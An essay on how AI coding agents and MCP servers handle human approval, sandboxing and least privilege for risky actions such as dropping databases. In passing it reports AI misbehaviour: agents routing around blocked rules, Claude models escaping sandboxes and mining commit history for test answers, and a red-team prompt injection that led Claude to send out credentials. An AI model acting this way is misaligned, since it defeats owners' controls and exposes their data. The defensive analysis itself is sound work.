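For build jobs, Anthropic offers a stricter mode called `dontAsk`, which turns every prompt into a denial and skips the callback. An MCP server's author can mark a tool as requiring a person, and Claude Code then denies the tool in this mode even if the owner has approved it in advance. The host refuses based on what the server declares the tool needs, whereas in elicitation the server decides whether to refuse based on what the client declares it can do. Having the host refuse makes sense because it has better information about whether the run is unattended. However,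 the mark is Anthropic's addition to the protocol, so a server's author can't assume that other hosts will honor it.

A refused call doesn't necessarily end the run. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives a reason, which in most sessions is the name of the rule the action broke. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. A scripted run usually has nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked and Claude keeps working. Claude might then find a safer way to finish the task, or look for another way to do what the rule was meant to prevent.

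Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on limits that the owner sets beforehand. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* describes scripted runs as read-only by default and says wider access requires an explicit option. For tools outside the sandbox, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* requires approval for every call to a tool that its server labels destructive, even if the server also labels it read-only.

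An owner can set Codex's approval policy to `never`, so that it asks nothing and does what it can within its limits. They can also have Codex automatically reject some kinds of prompt and show them the rest. For example, they could reject all the agent's requests for wider permissions but still answer questions from MCP servers. This suits someone who is at the keyboard but doesn't want the agent's access to grow during the session.

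Codex has also misreported to the agent why a call failed. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls*, describes scripted runs in which calls to MCP tools failed with the message "user cancelled MCP tool call", although no user had cancelled anything. One of the tools only searched OpenAI's documentation, and the user argued that Codex should either run such tools or return a precise permission error. This is a single report about a pre-release version, but an agent that receives this message could reasonably conclude that a person had considered the call and rejected it, and might then tell its owner so.

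### Pausing when the user stops watching

The designs so far depend on whether a prompt can reach anyone. A browser agent can apply a stricter test, whether the user is watching, because it often works in a window that the user has open. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it included a "watch mode" for some sensitive sites, such as email. If the user became inactive or left the page, the agent paused until they came back. The pause covered everything the agent might do on the site, so OpenAI didn't have to decide which clicks were dangerous, and the task waited instead of failing.

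Operator shows that a company can build such a gate, but it is weak evidence of what browser agents do now, because OpenAI retired it as a separate product later in 2025. Mouse and keyboard activity is also only a rough sign of attention. Still, watch mode came closer to measuring oversight capacity than a declared capability does, since a client can declare support for elicitation while its user is away.

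### Broken automation and advance approval

Refusals break automation that people rely on. People have agents clear out test databases every night so that nobody has to be there, and a server that fails closed stops the job every time. The owner will look for a way around the refusal, and the easiest one may be worse than the original risk. In the forum report about Codex, the same tool worked once the user switched to full access, which removes the sandbox.

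*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice for Codex users in general. Until OpenAI added an automated reviewer, users could either put up with frequent approval requests or choose Full Access mode, which removed the friction but reduced oversight. If many owners respond to refusals by choosing full access, failing closed could leave agents less supervised than a more lenient rule would.

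Defenders of failing closed can reply that an owner doesn't need to be present to approve an action. They can name the actions that the job needs beforehand, and the host can refuse the rest. In Claude Code, the settings for the nightly cleanup might look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "dontAsk",
    "allow": ["mcp__testdata__drop-database"]
  }
}
```

The rule allows one tool on one server, here called "testdata". The agent can drop databases through that server, and Claude Code denies any other call that would have needed a prompt. But the rule doesn't specify a database, so if the "testdata" server can also reach "customers", the owner has approved dropping that database too. To prevent this, the owner would have to connect the server with credentials that cover only test data, or write a hook that checks the database's name on every call.

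Mistakes in a list of approved actions tend to be safe, and they are easier to spot than mistakes in a list of forbidden ones. Claude Code ignores an entry meant to approve every tool with a bare `*`, so the job breaks and the owner notices. By contrast, AWS's API server matches commands only by their exact names, so an owner who wants to forbid deletions has to list every delete command, and the server won't block any they forget. Google warns that Gemini CLI currently ignores policy files stored in a project's folder, so a deny rule there has no effect. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for starting from no access and listing the exceptions applies here with little change.

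Approving an action in the host doesn't help if the server refuses it. The owner may have allowed the drop in Claude Code, but the server still receives a call with no declared elicitation, and MCP has no standard way for the client to tell it that the owner already approved the action. The owner has to change the server's settings too. With AWS's API server, they could give the build job its own copy of the server and leave the commands it needs off that copy's list of commands requiring consent. A customer of a hosted server can do this only if the provider offers such a setting.

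An advance approval also gives the owner less information than a live prompt would. They approve a kind of action before the agent has chosen a target, so they can't catch the agent mistaking "customers" for a test copy. But they decide only once, with time to think, and the person who writes the settings is more likely to have the authority to decide than whoever is at the keyboard. For a routine job with a few predictable steps, these benefits probably outweigh the lost information. Advance approval works less well for an open-ended task, such as diagnosing and fixing a failed build, because the owner can't list the steps before the agent has worked them out.

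For open-ended work, the owner can let the agent prepare the risky step and leave it for a person to carry out. OpenAI's guide to non-interactive runs includes a sample job in which Codex repairs a failing build. The agent has read-only access to the shared repository and saves its changes as a patch. A separate job, which runs no agent, turns the patch into a pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect) and asks people to review it before merging. In the nightly cleanup, the agent could likewise list the databases it considers disposable, and a person could delete them in the morning. The agent would still make its mistake about "customers", but the person would see the name on the list and might recognize it before deleting the database.

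## The case for running the action and leaving approval to the host

MongoDB's server fails open, so it runs the build job's "drop database" without anyone confirming it there. A reasonable argument for this is that the server's prompt is an extra check on top of the host's, so its absence is a poor reason to take a tool away from someone who may already have approved the call.

Couchbase, another database company, made the same choice. According to its *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls*, a tool runs without confirmation if the client doesn't support elicitation. By default, none of its tools requires confirmation. An operator names the tools that do, and the prompt covers only those, even if another tool can delete the same records.

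MongoDB's server has a default list of tools that should prompt for confirmation, including those that drop a database, delete many records at once or create a database user. Operators can change the list through a setting that MCP Registry, a public catalog of servers, describes as requiring a client that supports elicitation. If the client doesn't support it, the listed tools run without a prompt, though an operator could take the description to mean that they won't run at all. MongoDB warns elsewhere: "Don't assume that a confirmation prompt appears before a risky operation runs."

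MongoDB's server fails closed only when a client that declared support for elicitation returns an error instead of an answer. In that case, it doesn't run the tool. Treating this client differently from one that never supported elicitation is defensible, because the error may have hidden a person's refusal, which can't happen without elicitation.

MCP added elicitation in June 2025, when many servers and clients were already in use. If a server adds prompts and fails closed, older clients lose tools that used to work, whereas failing open changes nothing for them.

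### How many clients can relay a question

Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list, covers 113 applications and software libraries. Only 16, about one in seven, list elicitation. These include the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and VS Code, but not ChatGPT, Claude Desktop or Gemini CLI.

The list gives a hobby project the same weight as ChatGPT, so it's a poor guide to the share of tool calls that come from clients that can prompt the user. Entries may also be out of date, since someone has to submit each correction. Support for elicitation is probably growing. According to Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026), agents that connect to servers through the company's software gained the feature in July.

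Still, a server that failed closed would withhold its riskier tools from most of the clients on the list, including some that ask the user for approval but aren't listed as supporting elicitation. LM Studio, which runs models on the user's own computer, and Langdock, an AI platform for companies, both show a confirmation screen for tool calls. Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, asks the user to approve each command.

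Nobody seems to know how common it is for hosts to show their own confirmation screens. The community list tracks 14 features, but this isn't one of them.

Whether a server should refuse calls that arrive without elicitation depends on how many of them come from unattended jobs. If a broken build wastes one hour and a lost database wastes 30, refusing is better when more than one drop in 31 is a mistake. Suppose that one in 20 of the drops an agent proposes is a mistake, and that people who see the host's own dialog stop four-fifths of those mistakes. About one in 96 of the drops that get past the dialog is then a mistake, so the server should run them. The build job has no dialog, so one in 20 of its drops is still a mistake, and the server should refuse them. But the server can't tell these calls apart, so it has to apply the same rule to both. With these numbers, refusing is the better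 rule only if more than about 55% of the calls come from unattended jobs.

The mistake rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the company has no backup and loses 300 hours instead of 30, the threshold falls to one in 301, and the server should refuse even if every call has passed a dialog. The argument for running the action is therefore strongest for changes that people can undo, and dropping a live database is one of the worst examples for it.

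### What the host knows and what it owes the user

The host has access to the conversation and the owner's settings, but the server doesn't. If the owner has approved a nightly cleanup in those settings, for example, a server that refuses to run it overrides a decision the owner had the authority to make.

The host also sees which tools the agent has from other servers. In *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026) argue that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. A tool that searches email is more dangerous if the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send data to outsiders, because instructions hidden in a page could lead it to leak private messages. The email server's developer can't know about the other tools, so only the host can ask for approval when the combination becomes dangerous.

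Another argument is that a second prompt can do harm. MongoDB's server sends its question to every client that supports elicitation, whether or not the host has already asked, so a VS Code user might get one dialog from the host and another from the server about the same drop. People who see many prompts may stop reading them. This is a fair objection to servers that ask too often, but it doesn't show that a server should treat a missing prompt as approval.

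MCP's rules partly support leaving approval to the host. Model Context Protocol recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use, show when it invokes one, and ask the user to confirm operations. It also recommends that clients log tool use. Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients call their tools, and sanitize outputs, but they aren't required to ask a person for approval. A server author who controls access carefully and leaves approval to the host is therefore following the specification closely.

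The weakness is that MCP only recommends that hosts ask for confirmation, so a developer can build a host that never asks and still comply. Users can also turn prompts off. VS Code has a setting that approves tools automatically, and IBM's coding tool Bob can do the same for tools the user trusts.

If the build job's host forwards the drop without checking it, a server that leaves approval to the host is relying on a step that nobody performs. Some hosts refuse the drop instead, as Gemini CLI and Claude Code do by default in scripted runs. A server that fails open is much less worrying behind such a host, because the drop reaches it only if the owner's settings allow it.

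### What a tool's labels tell the host

A host that wants to ask before dangerous calls needs to know which calls are dangerous. Servers can help by attaching labels called annotations to their tools. MongoDB labels its drop tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "drop-database",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true
  }
}
```

MCP has four such hints, which the annotations post on the Model Context Protocol blog sets out along with their defaults:

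| Hint | What it describes | Assumed if missing | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No | Skip the confirmation for a read-only tool |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can be destructive, as opposed to only adding things | Yes | Warn the user before a destructive call |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure if repeating is safe |
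| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious, so a host should treat an unlabeled tool as potentially destructive. Many servers ship without labels, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A host that applied them strictly would ask the user to approve every call to an unlabeled server, including harmless searches.

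The hints are also only as reliable as the server that supplies them. When contributors were designing them, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server. The specification ultimately called all of them hints and left each client to decide how much weight to give them.

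Trust in a server matters most when its label makes the host less careful. If a server falsely labels its delete tool as read-only, a host that relies on the label skips the approval dialog. Relying on a destructive label from an unknown server carries little risk, since the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. Codex treats destructive labels this way, so it would normally prompt the user before MongoDB's drop, whether or not the server also requested confirmation.

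Hungerford and colleagues report that most clients treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it, and draw no further distinctions. They also found no client that showed annotations in its approval prompts. A user deciding whether to approve the drop in March 2026 would therefore have seen the tool's name, and perhaps its arguments, but not the server's warning that the tool was destructive.

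Honest labels can mislead too. MongoDB marks its tools for creating things as non-destructive because they only add resources. One of them adds entries to the list of internet addresses allowed to connect to a database, and a single broad entry can expose the database to every address on the internet. A host that asks for approval only for destructive tools would let this call through without asking.

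By default, MongoDB's server requests its own confirmation for that tool. This prompt adds to the host's because MongoDB identified a risk that the destructive label doesn't cover. If the client doesn't support elicitation, the server's prompt disappears and nobody is asked. This seriously weakens the argument that the host's approval makes the server's unnecessary. The argument holds for "drop database", where a careful host has the information it needs to ask, but not for risks that the host can't detect from the label.

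A Model Context Protocol working group still lists as an open question how annotations should interact with requirements for human approval. Hungerford and colleagues advise developers who need a guarantee to get it from authorization, network controls or sandboxing, and to use annotations only for decisions where an occasional wrong annotation is acceptable.

### Passing the question to the model

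When a client lacks elicitation, some servers pass the request for confirmation to the model instead of refusing or running the action. One example is the open-source server from Okta, a company that manages user accounts and logins for other companies. In release notes from March, Okta (2026) announced that critical operations such as deleting applications and deactivating users now required explicit confirmation. For clients without elicitation, the server would return a message "for the LLM to handle confirmation".

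Test code from Okta (2026) shows how this works for deleting a group of users. The first call deletes nothing and returns a result roughly like this:

```json
{
  "confirmation_required": true,
  "message": "Call confirm_delete_group to delete group 00g1234567890ABCDEF.",
  "tool_to_use": "confirm_delete_group"
}
```

To go ahead, the agent calls `confirm_delete_group` with the group's identifier and the word "DELETE". Any other word cancels the deletion.

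The purpose is to let the model "relay the confirmation request to the user", according to *Elicitation note okta-1117761*, a proposed documentation note by sophiajose-okta (2026). This could work well in a chat. The model explains what it's about to delete, and the user replies in the conversation where they gave the instruction. They can also ask questions before they decide, which a form with one checkbox doesn't allow.

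But the server can't check that this conversation took place. The model can supply "DELETE" without input from a person, and the server receives the same call either way. In the build job, only the model is available to answer. Websites sometimes make people type a word like this before a deletion because typing slows them down and gives them time to think, but it barely slows a model.

The extra step may still prevent some mistakes. The model gets another chance to check the group it's about to delete against its instructions. The host may also show its own dialog for the second call, and the tool name `confirm_delete_group` is a strong hint to the user that something irreversible is about to happen. In the running example, though, an agent that has mistaken "customers" for a test copy would probably confirm the drop.

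Okta's server also treated user accounts differently. The early-2026 tests for deactivating and deleting users require the operation to go ahead without confirmation if the client doesn't support elicitation (Okta, 2026). According to a comment, this was the behavior before elicitation, because these tools never had a separate confirmation step. An agent in such a client would have had to complete an extra step before deleting a group but not before deactivating an employee's account, even though the release notes list deactivation as an action that requires confirmation.

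The same tests pass only if the operation goes ahead when the client does support elicitation but the prompt fails with an error. Okta (2026) separately tests a shared function with an option, off by default, that treats a missing or failed prompt as a confirmation. Later versions may behave differently.

Keeping the old behavior is a sensible reason to proceed with older clients. It's a much weaker reason to proceed after an error, because a client that supports elicitation has a way to reach the user, and the server could try again. MITRE's description of software that falls back to a less secure state after a failure fits this case better than it fits MongoDB's skipped prompt.

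### A dialog from the server itself

A server that runs on the user's computer can ask the user directly. NCP, an open-source server that finds and manages other MCP servers for an agent, does this on Macs. portel-dev's *Elicitation Testing Guide* (2025) explains that Claude Desktop returned the error "Method not found" when NCP sent it questions. NCP now responds to that error by opening an ordinary macOS dialog outside Claude's window. If the agent wants to install a new server, the dialog shows the server's name and the command it will run, and warns that the server will execute code. The user can approve or cancel.

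Here a person answers, unless the agent can also control the mouse. The client isn't involved, so it doesn't matter what it declares or whether its developer has written a handler that accepts everything. If Claude Desktop later supports elicitation, NCP will use that instead.

The method works only in limited settings. MongoDB's hosted server runs in a data center and can't open a window on the user's screen. The guide also rules out dialogs when someone runs NCP from the command line, and nobody would see one in an unattended job. Because the dialog appears outside the conversation, users may have to switch back to Claude to work out why the agent wants the new server.

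The guide warns anyone who relies on such a gate that NCP's automated tests can pass even if no dialog ever appears. It tells developers to install the software, watch for the dialog, and check that clicking "Cancel" stops the operation.

A remote server could achieve a similar effect by returning a link to its own approval page as an ordinary tool result, much as Nuxt's GitHub example does. This would work even with clients that don't support elicitation. The model would pass on the link but couldn't approve the drop itself unless it had access to a browser where the user was signed in.

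### Who has to supply the oversight

MCP recommends that hosts ask for approval, but it isn't law. The EU's AI Act assigns legal duties, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system in its work.

Article 14 lets the provider of a high-risk system arrange human oversight by building measures into the system where technically feasible, by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or by doing both. The provider can therefore leave some of the work to the deployer, but it must work out for itself what oversight the system needs.

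Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the right competence and authority, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They may organize their own staff as they see fit.

Suppose a company (the provider) sells employers (the deployers) an agent that ranks job applicants and stores the results in a database. To guard against mistaken deletions, the provider could build a confirmation dialog into the agent and instruct employers to use it only in a client that supports elicitation, with a trained recruiter at the screen. An employer that ran the agent overnight with nobody at the screen would be ignoring those instructions.

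The database company is usually neither provider nor deployer in this example. Article 25 requires businesses that supply tools or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Publicly available free and open-source tools are exempt. Okta's open-source server would probably be exempt, but a paid, hosted server might not be. In either case, the agent's provider would be wise to find out what the server does when it can't request a person's approval, because the provider is still responsible for arranging oversight.

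The Act rarely requires approval before each action. Article 14 mostly covers people's ability to understand, override and stop a system. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it's for, not on how much damage its tools can do. The Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and safety functions in critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A system with a listed use can still avoid the classification if it doesn't profile people and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task. Clearing out test data isn't a listed use, even if the agent doing it can delete every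 customer record a company has.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

For most coding agents, voluntary guidance is more relevant than the Act. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, covers approval under "Excessive Agency" in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. It recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before they happen, and it allows developers to put this check in the tool or in the system the tool acts on. MongoDB's prompt follows that advice when the client supports elicitation, but not when the build job calls the tool.

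Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents is addressed to the organizations that deploy them. Under it, they should decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, with irreversible actions as a leading example. A company following it would have to decide who approves "drop customers" before connecting the agent, then check that its host sends that person the approval request.

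## The case for limiting what the agent can reach

If the build job's credentials cover only test databases, the database rejects the call to drop "customers", whether or not anyone is at the keyboard and whatever the client has declared. This approach, called containment, gives the agent too little access to do serious harm, so less depends on somebody stopping it in time.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Approval gates reduce the likelihood, while containment reduces the damage and so weakens the case for refusing unattended calls. The earlier threshold of one mistaken drop in 31 was based on a mistake being 30 times as bad as a broken build. If the job can reach only test databases, and having to restore one is no worse than a broken build, refusing is better only when more than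 half of the drops are mistakes. The server could then reasonably run them without asking anyone.

An owner can limit what the agent can reach by restricting the account it uses, choosing which tools the server offers, setting limits in the operating system, or giving the agent a separate machine.

### Accounts and cloud permissions

For the nightly cleanup, the owner could create an account that can list and drop databases on the test cluster but has no rights on the live one.

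Some cloud providers can also apply stricter rules to agents than to the people they work for. When a call comes through one of the MCP servers that AWS hosts, that server marks the request, and the customer's permission rules can check for the mark. AWS gives an example in which agents can read stored files but can't delete them. A similar rule for databases might look like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
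  "Action": ["rds:DeleteDBInstance", "rds:DeleteDBCluster"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" } }
}
```

A developer with the same credentials can still delete a database by hand. The mark is also better evidence than a declared capability, because AWS's server adds it and the client can't leave it out.

But the mark records only the route a call took. If the agent also has a terminal and the developer's credentials, a deletion it sends directly to AWS carries no mark, so the rule doesn't apply. A separate account with fewer rights limits what the agent can do by either route.

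### Read-only servers

A server can also leave out its dangerous tools. In Couchbase's read-only mode, the tools that change data never load, so the model has no delete tool to call. Because the operator chooses this mode for the whole server, every client gets the same tool list, which avoids the caching problems of hiding tools from some clients.

Read-only mode restricts one server, though, and the agent may have other ways to reach the same data. AWS describes account permissions as the primary security control for its API server and the read-only setting as an extra layer. The documentation for that server, which AWS has since replaced, also warns about a "working directory" setting, which an operator could easily mistake for a sandbox. The setting controls where the server starts, but the server can still read and write anywhere the user can.

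The nightly cleanup needs the drop tool, so its owner can't simply remove it. Something has to check which database each call names. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of software frameworks for building agents. By default, these frameworks control which tools an agent has but don't authorize each call. This allows what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An agent with a legitimate drop tool becomes one if it follows an instruction in a file to drop "customers".

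### Limits on files and the network

An agent with a terminal can run almost any program its user can. An operating-system sandbox restricts the files and network addresses those programs can reach. The operating system applies the limits while a program runs, so they hold even if a harmless-looking command does something unexpected.

Claude Code has a sandbox of this kind for shell commands. By default, according to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and its list of allowed internet domains starts empty. It can read almost everything on the computer, including files containing passwords and keys, unless the owner blocks them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out keys it has read, and an agent that can write anywhere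 could change the system to get network access.

Most database drivers can't connect from inside the sandbox, so a script that Claude writes to drop "customers" directly will usually fail. The MCP tool call still works because MCP servers, like Claude's own file tools, run outside this sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the same gap in Codex, where MCP servers have separate controls. The sandbox makes it harder for the agent to get around the MCP server, but only the server and its credentials limit what the drop tool can do.

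A developer whose script has to reach a database can exempt the script from the sandbox. The script then runs with the developer's full access, and Claude can edit it if it's in the project folder. Anthropic's example adds a rule that prompts the developer before each run, but at night the developer may not be there to answer.

Sandboxes can fail open or closed too. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If the owner turns it on but a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the owner has also set `failIfUnavailable`. Codex refuses to run a command if the computer can't enforce the chosen policy. Running without the sandbox lets a developer keep working, but it's the wrong default for a scheduled job, because nobody may notice for months that the sandbox never started.

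Claude can also ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the user decides, and in `dontAsk` mode Claude Code denies the request. In the mode that skips all prompts, the command runs. A rule that allows a command in advance also allows its rerun outside the sandbox, which an owner could easily overlook. Owners can turn these reruns off.

### Disposable machines

The strongest form of containment gives the agent its own computer. A container is a sealed-off environment that shares the core of the host's operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own operating system. The owner can delete either one after the run.

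In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. It can do little damage there, but it can't work on the user's own files. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and the virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects. The user can make that folder read-only, or let Claude write to it but not delete from it.

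A developer using Claude Code can usually judge whether a shell command is safe, but many office workers using Cowork can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a stronger boundary. Anthropic generally advises matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to evaluate what the agent is about to do. Under that advice, what an agent may do still depends on the user's capacity for oversight, but the product's designer assesses that capacity in advance, so no client has to declare it.

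A virtual machine protects the computer it runs on, but the customer database is somewhere else. If the build job runs in a fresh virtual machine that contains the live database's password, the command to drop the database still succeeds. Codex's cloud service partly addresses this by making an owner's secrets available during setup and removing them before the agent starts. Claude Code's web version keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. A separate program checks each request, for example to confirm that Claude is pushing code to the permitted branch, before attaching the real token. A company could do the same with a database password and let the agent drop only test databases.

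Isolation also makes oversight harder. Corporate security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. If an agent does something harmful inside the virtual machine at night, the company may find out later than it would have without the isolation.

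### Tiers in Codex and Claude Code

Codex has three sandbox tiers. The owner combines one with an approval policy, which determines when Codex stops to ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe the main combinations:

| Tier | If Codex may ask (`on-request`) | If Codex never asks (`never`) |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Reads files, and asks before editing, running commands or using the network | Only reads files |
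| `workspace-write` | Edits files and runs commands in the project folder, and asks before going further | Does the same work, but can't go further |
| `danger-full-access` | Has no sandbox boundary to ask about | Acts with the user's full access |

Codex recommends the middle tier with `on-request` when it starts in a folder under version control, where people can undo changes, and `read-only` elsewhere. Network access for commands is off in both. Unattended runs start in the `read-only` tier, so the owner of a job that edits files has to choose a wider one:

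```
codex exec --sandbox workspace-write "Remove outdated test fixtures"
```

Within its own company, OpenAI rules out the full-access tier and doesn't give Codex open-ended access to the internet.

A newer system in Codex, still in beta in mid-2026, lets owners define their own tiers, called permission profiles. A profile could let Codex edit a project but not read the files in it that hold passwords. Owners need to be careful when they switch, because the old and new settings don't combine. If an old sandbox setting remains in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally ignores the default profile, however strict it is.

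Claude Code separates the two decisions more fully. A permission mode determines which calls run without a prompt, and the owner chooses the isolation independently. Anthropic compares several kinds:

| Isolation | What it restricts | Use in unattended runs |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the build machine's own | Nothing extra | Suits `dontAsk` with an exact list of approved tools |
| Shell sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Too little protection alone if Claude runs fully unattended |
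| Sandbox runtime or container | All of Claude Code, including file tools and local MCP servers | Suits runs that skip prompts |
| Virtual machine | The same, with a separate operating system | Suits runs that skip prompts and need the strongest separation |

Claude Code has no equivalent of Codex's read-only default. Its scripted runs start without a sandbox and rely on Manual mode to refuse actions. Either default would normally stop an agent from deleting project files, but a developer who loosens Claude Code's permission mode has no second barrier unless they have added one.

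Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists isolation as "Required" for runs that skip all prompts. Claude Code doesn't check for a container, so meeting this requirement is mostly up to the owner. On Linux and macOS, however, Claude Code refuses to start in this mode with full administrator rights. Rules that forbid a tool still apply when prompts are off, so the owner of a nightly job could block "drop database" by name and let everything else run inside the container.

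### Fewer prompts

The most widely quoted result for sandboxing is Anthropic's finding that it cut permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight. The figure comes from use inside Anthropic, and the post that introduced it doesn't give the number of users or the time period.

The figure is good evidence that most of the actions Claude Code used to ask about, such as editing a project file or running its tests, fit inside a modest boundary. But it counts prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the sandbox prevented harm. The reduction in prompts probably also depends on the work. A team whose agents mostly change remote databases could expect a smaller reduction, since the shell sandbox doesn't cover MCP tools.

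Somebody also has to maintain the boundary. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's shell sandbox, and some command-line tools for GitHub and Google's cloud can fail there on a Mac. Exempting a tool from the sandbox gives the agent back some of the access the sandbox took away.

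### Matching the four clients to a tier

Containment can't fully replace an approval gate for the desktop user, who may have good reasons to drop a live database. It can do more for the other clients:

| Client | Tier | Database account | Result of "drop customers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop application with a dialog | Project folder only, with prompts for wider access | The user's own | The user decides |
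| Application that cannot relay questions | Project folder only, with the host's own prompts if it has any | Read-only for live data | The database rejects it |
| Unattended build job | Disposable container or virtual machine, without prompts | Test databases only | The database rejects it |
| Gateway | None of its own, because the agents run elsewhere | Each caller's own, or read-only if it can't identify the caller | Depends on the caller's account |

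The second client benefits most from limiting what the agent can reach. A server that fails closed removes the drop tool for this user entirely, and one that fails open relies on a host dialog that may not exist. With a read-only account for live data and a normal one for test data, the user keeps the tool for test data, where mistakes do little harm.

Which database account the gateway uses matters more than any sandbox. If the gateway connects with one shared account, that account must have every right that any caller needs, so the build job gets the desktop user's right to drop "customers".

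### Working out what a task needs

Least privilege requires someone to know which access is necessary, and agents judge this poorly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that an earlier study tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios, and that six of them chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The agent in the running example would make the same mistake if it dropped a whole test database to remove a few old records.

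One response is to teach agents restraint. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests a system prompt that tells agents to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. The paper also proposes training that rewards staying with low-privilege tools and tolerating temporary failures. Both remedies rest on the assumption that a temporary failure can push an agent toward a stronger tool. They would make over-reach less common, but an agent that has the stronger tool can still use it.

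*Progent* (2025) enforces limits outside the model. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments, and they can specify what happens after a call is blocked. A rule for the cleanup could allow "drop database" only for names that begin with "test_". Progent can also have a language model write the rules from the user's request, then check after each tool result whether they need updating.

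Letting a model update the rules makes Progent more flexible but easier to mislead. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that malicious text in a tool result could lead the model to loosen its own restrictions. Progent makes this harder by using one prompt to decide whether to update the rules and another to write the update, so an attacker has to manipulate the model at both steps. For a routine job such as the cleanup, fixed rules written by a person avoid the problem.

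MiniScope, another system for limiting agents, is designed to calculate the smallest set of permissions sufficient for a task. It works with OAuth scopes, the named permissions users grant when they connect one application to another. Some scopes include others, as permission to edit files might include permission to read them. MiniScope assigns weights to permissions and uses an optimization program to find the sufficient set with the lowest total weight.

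*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one best answer, and there may be more than one. Suppose one permission allows the agent to drop any database on the test cluster, and another allows it to drop databases whose names start with "test_" on every cluster. Either is enough for the cleanup, and neither contains the other. The first is dangerous if someone has put a live database on the test cluster, and the second is dangerous if a live database has a name that starts with "test_". A program can choose between them only if somebody has decided which risk is worse.

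It's also hard to tell how well such systems work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds no agreed way to evaluate them and argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks prevented. A system that blocked every drop would score perfectly on attacks prevented, but it would also block the nightly cleanup.

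The same paper explains why a single permission setting rarely achieves least privilege. For the cleanup, the owner has to decide whether the agent gets the drop tool, at which steps it may use the tool, which databases it may drop, how much data comes back to the model, and how much of this access a subagent inherits. MongoDB's account permissions can limit which databases the agent may drop, but they can't determine whether a particular step needs a drop.

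MCP recommends that clients start with minimal access and request more when they need it. This works well at the desktop, where the user can consider each request. In the build job, nobody can answer a request for more access, so the owner has to set the limits before the run starts.

### Boundaries in practice

An internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 provides some of the clearest evidence for containment. A researcher tricked an employee into running Claude Code with a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking the employee for approval might have helped little, because they had just given Claude the instruction themselves. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

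Owners shouldn't count on a model to respect a limit that nothing enforces. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a code project's saved history for the answers to a coding test. It finds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions, often in ways nobody thought to forbid.

A company that wrongly believes its agents are isolated has made much the same error as a server that wrongly treats a client as able to reach a person. That doesn't make approval prompts the better protection, though. If the company ran a thousand agents at once, no team could review their actions one at a time.

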